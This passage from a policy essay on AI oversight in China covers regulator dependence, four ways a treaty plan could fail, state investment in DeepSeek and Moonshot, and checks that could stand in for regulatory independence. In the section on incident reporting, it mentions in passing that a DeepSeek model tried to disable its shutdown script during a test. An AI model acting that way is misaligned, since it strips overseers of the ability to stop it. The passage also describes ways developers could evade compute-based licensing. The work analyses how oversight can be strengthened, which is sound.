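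The claim that the regulator will give way is the weakest as worded. It would be more accurate to say that the regulator can't be more reliable than the leadership. A regulator without independence follows the leadership, which sometimes chooses safety, as it did when it stopped approving nuclear plants after Fukushima. At such times dependence makes a regulator stronger, because companies know the leadership backs it.

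The fourth premise is the most worrying. The ability to find flaws in almost any software makes a model dangerous, but also valuable to an intelligence agency. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a discussion among specialists from June 2026, one contributor said that Anthropic's Mythos had prompted both concern in China about the country's cyber defences and new urgency about building comparable offensive tools. No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have had to choose between the two, so this premise rests on incentives rather than on past behaviour.

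Whether anything can make up for the regulator's lack of independence depends on what else China builds. Policy could change this premise more easily than the others.

### Four ways oversight could fail

Some proposals for controlling AI worldwide assume independent regulators. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would suspend work on the most powerful models for 20 years and require licences for models above a certain size. A regulator in each country could halt training, revoke licences and dissolve a company. In a brief for governments, ControlAI proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators of this kind.

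A red-team study, which looks for ways a plan could go wrong, tested the treaty against Chinese politics and found four likely failures.

A regulator could fail to enforce the treaty without being ordered to ignore it. Officials might accept one understated report about a training run, then one suspiciously weak test result, until a company was close to building superintelligence and the regulator was either unaware or complicit. An agency can also lack power from the start, as China's electricity regulator did. The government created it in the early 2000s, left control of prices with the planning agency, and abolished it in 2013. The study also cites the halting of Ant Group's share offering, but political pressure made regulators stricter in that case, which shows that they follow political signals, not that they are lenient.

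The proposed remedy is to stop demanding that the regulator be independent and instead ask for competence, transparency and outside oversight, as in the nuclear industry. That is realistic, but the nuclear regulator dealt with hazards it could measure and had a long history of foreign visits, and AI regulators have neither advantage.

Local officials might protect a successful AI company by helping with its safety assessment, filtering what reaches Beijing, or delaying an inspection, much as they did for polluting factories. According to the study, the problem extends to cloud companies. The treaty would have them identify their customers and shut down computing on request, but provinces such as Guizhou have built up data centres that they would want to protect.

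The remedy here is outside supervision of local officials. Beijing could send inspectors, and an international body could offer training and equipment as "capacity-building", which would also let it observe what those officials do. Chinese officials would recognise this as monitoring, but Beijing might welcome the extra information about its provinces.

Developers could evade the licences, which would depend largely on how much computing power they used for training. A company could train several smaller models, each below the limit, and combine them after passing an audit. It could also buy chips on the grey market. The limits are also becoming a poorer guide to danger, because Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's V3 came close to much larger Western models with far less training. A model can also gain ability by computing for longer when it answers, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

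The main Chinese example is the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited flaws in Android phones to collect data and interfere with rival apps. Nobody inside the company had enough independence and technical skill to stop it. This shows that a large Chinese company was willing to break rules, but not that combining small models would produce a dangerous one. According to the study, evasion is more likely in China because competition is fierce and liability is weak, although American developers have many of the same incentives.

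Technical monitoring could help. Chips could regularly record snapshots of a model during training, and inspectors could check whether the training the developer reported would produce those snapshots. But Chinese chipmakers would have to build in the recording and Chinese data centres would have to leave it on, so monitoring, too, would work only if the government wanted it to.

China's leaders might sign the treaty while they need foreign chips and markets, then change their minds and leave once China could make its own chips and its models were near the frontier. The suggested remedy is to agree at the start on sanctions for leaving and rewards for staying, which would be access to chips with built-in controls and a share of the benefits from safe AI. The threat of sanctions is weaker because the United States already restricts chip sales to China. Offering chips as a reward would require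 the United States to relax those restrictions, which it shows little sign of wanting to do. According to the study, the United States has similar reasons to refuse or abandon such a treaty and may currently be the larger obstacle.

An independent regulator would help most against political pressure. It would help less against local protection or hidden training, and it could not stop a government from leaving a treaty.

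### The advantages of a single authority

China's leadership can act quickly because AI developers, app stores, cloud companies and network operators all answer to it, so one decision can reach all of them within a day. If a hosted AI agent were attacking hospitals, a government that had to establish its legal powers over each company separately might lose hours or days.

Companies also have few ways to reverse a decision. They can lobby while officials are drafting a rule, as Baidu did in 2023, but there is no known lawsuit against the central CAC. They also can't wait for an election to bring in a friendlier government.

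Chinese laboratories would probably comply with stricter safety rules too. Graylin and colleagues found that the leading ones generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. This is usually a criticism, but it implies that they would test for severe dangers if the state required it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the existing assessments as a foundation for such testing, and interprets the numerical limits in the national test standard as a sign of willingness to impose "capability-based AI safety standards". Those limits count bad answers and don't yet measure dangerous capabilities, but Chinese companies and officials are already used to pass marks.

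China's leaders have their own reasons to want such rules. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that a global AI catastrophe would harm them along with everyone else, so they should favour measures that make one less likely without much sacrifice. They may have even more to lose than elected leaders, because an uncontrolled AI system would threaten the Party's monopoly on power.

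Some Chinese experts make related arguments in official outlets. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that TC260's framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. AI Safety in China reported that Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a journal run by People's Daily that existential risks from AI belong on the national security agenda. Putting them there would matter because national security is one of the few goals that can compete with economic growth for Beijing's attention.

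But officials can fear a catastrophe without believing that a particular model will cause one. The leaders of China's railway ministry did not want a train crash either, but probably thought the signals were good enough.

### When the state is investor and customer

The state also funds the companies it would have to restrain. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). That figure covers the whole market, but the leading AI developers have state investors too.

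DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first funding round, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, which relays a report by The Information. Investors had to put their money into a partnership run by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, with no voting rights and no exit for five years. The only exception was the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly, has voting rights and can sell at any time, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises over USD 7 bln in debut funding round*.

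More state money followed in DeepSeek's second funding round in October 2026, which included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Company records list the state telecom groups China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). China Daily reported that Moonshot's shareholders include China Mobile and state-backed funds from Beijing and Shanghai.

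The state can still act quickly, since owning shares in a company does not stop it from closing the company's service. But it may be less willing to, because halting DeepSeek's best model would now reduce the value of state investments and could deprive government offices and state-owned companies of a product they use.

State investment also makes industry influence harder to see, because a state fund can object from inside the government, while a private company has to lobby officials from outside. The Next Web's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* lists "regulatory protection" among the things state investors usually bring. Such investment also gives local governments a direct financial motive to protect companies. Moonshot is based in Beijing, so the city's cyberspace office would normally review its filings first, and a state fund from the same city owns some of its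 shares.

The leaders' fear of losing control should survive best, because it does not depend on who owns the company. But warnings would reach them partly through officials who want the investment to succeed.

State ownership could also improve safety. The national AI fund could use its votes in DeepSeek to demand outside testing, and might learn things that regulators cannot. The Next Web expects state investors to press for compliance with Chinese AI safety rules, among other political demands. No fund is publicly known to have used its position to delay a dangerous model. Judging by China's nuclear plants and railways, state ownership is probably less harmful if the agency that judges safety is separate from those that hold the shares and promote the industry.

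### Substitutes for independence

Other checks could do some of the work of an independent regulator.

| Check | What it could add | For frontier AI in China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central inspectors | A way around local officials | The CAC reviews filings a second time; no known inspection teams for laboratories |
| Incident reporting | Warnings before a disaster | Emergency guidance for public services; no known duty to report dangerous behaviour in a laboratory |
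| Whistleblower protection | Information that companies hide | A detailed proposal in a scholars' draft law |
| Published test results | Evidence that anyone can examine | Few results, and no general duty to publish them |
| Party committees in companies | A direct line from inside a company to the Party | Committees exist; no known role in testing models |
| Foreign or international verification | Evidence that Beijing does not control | Foreign tests of open-weight models; no inspection agreement |

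*Central inspectors* would be the easiest to introduce, because Beijing has used them before against pollution. A team could arrive at a laboratory with its own test questions and run the model itself. This would make it easier to detect problems and harder for local officials to protect companies, provided Beijing could find enough specialists.

Incident reporting works best when it covers near misses. Network operators in China already have to report cybersecurity incidents, and TC260's emergency guideline covers AI services that fail in public. A stronger rule would also cover a model that tries to disable its shutdown script during a test, as one of DeepSeek's did. Developers would need some assurance that they wouldn't be fined for an honest report, or they would have a good reason to look less carefully for problems.

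*Whistleblowers* can reveal what a company hides in its records, as an insider did in the Changsheng vaccine case. The most developed proposal for AI is Article 70 of the model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which its drafters added in March 2025. According to AI Safety in China, companies would have to set up internal reporting channels, and the central government would have to set up its own. Article 70 expressly covers people who report that a company has deliberately distorted a safety assessment, the type of fraud to which China's filing system is most vulnerable.

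Under the draft, a company that retaliated would face a penalty of at least twelve months' wages. A contributor to ChinaFile considers this protection broader than that in the EU's AI Act, which covers reports of specific breaches of that law. The draft may never become law, but an earlier expert draft, on personal information, offers a hopeful precedent. Zhang Xinbao, a professor at Renmin University, led that draft in 2019 and took part in the whole legislative process for the law China adopted in 2021.

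Published results are still rare, and a longer account of a company's methods may not make up for their absence. In April 2025 Alibaba and a standards institute under MIIT published an unusually detailed description of how Alibaba tests and filters its models. AI Safety in China found that the description mostly covered compliance with Chinese rules and did not discuss catastrophic risks.

Party committees operate inside many Chinese technology companies and research institutes. A committee member might hear about a failed safety test long before a regulator did, and could report it without going through local officials. However, the Party secretary of a private company is often one of its managers, and the Party might just as easily tell the committee to speed up a project. The finding that Party inspections made food regulators more open is too weak to settle the question.

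*Foreign verification* could show outsiders whether China was still keeping a promise. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. According to Concordia AI, he used the group's first meeting, in March 2026, to suggest exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results. But mutual recognition would require each side to trust the other's testers.

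Access is the main obstacle. Chinese researchers argue that a serious safety assessment requires access to the system, and Asia Society warns that officials in Washington can easily interpret this as a request for American technology. Chinese companies would have the same worry about American inspectors. The two countries could probably share test methods long before unreleased models.

Inspectors, whistleblowers and Party committees would mainly give the leadership better information. They would make the regulator more reliable as long as the leadership wanted safety, but could not restrain leaders who no longer did. Published results and foreign verification at least leave evidence that is hard for Beijing to withdraw.

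### Political control in the United States

The United States does not have an independent regulator for frontier AI either. In April 2026, according to Asia Society, the White House pushed out Collin Burns, the new head of the testing centre CAISI, after four days in the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order.

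Reddy reports in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within a few weeks the government had also used that order's "voluntary" review of new models to influence the release of two leading ones. Political leaders can therefore suddenly tighten or weaken American oversight, much as they can in China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the AI race also weakens the case for rules in Washington, much as in Beijing.

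A regulator independent of politicians could still have conflicts of interest with the industry it oversees. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* examines proposals for a body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by the industry. The article compares this arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but even public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

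Some weaknesses are more specific to one-party rule. China has no opposition party that could win power by promising stricter oversight, its courts are very unlikely to overrule the central leadership, and censors can suppress news of a failure. An American whistleblower whom the government ignores can go to Congress or a newspaper. The American press reported Burns's removal and the order to stop publishing evaluations, but a similar dismissal at the CAC might never become known.

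These checks make it easier to discover and correct a failure, but they do not guarantee that a policy will last. In May 2024 American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva. Asia Society notes that neither the talks nor the State Department post whose holder had helped lead them survived the change of administration in Washington.
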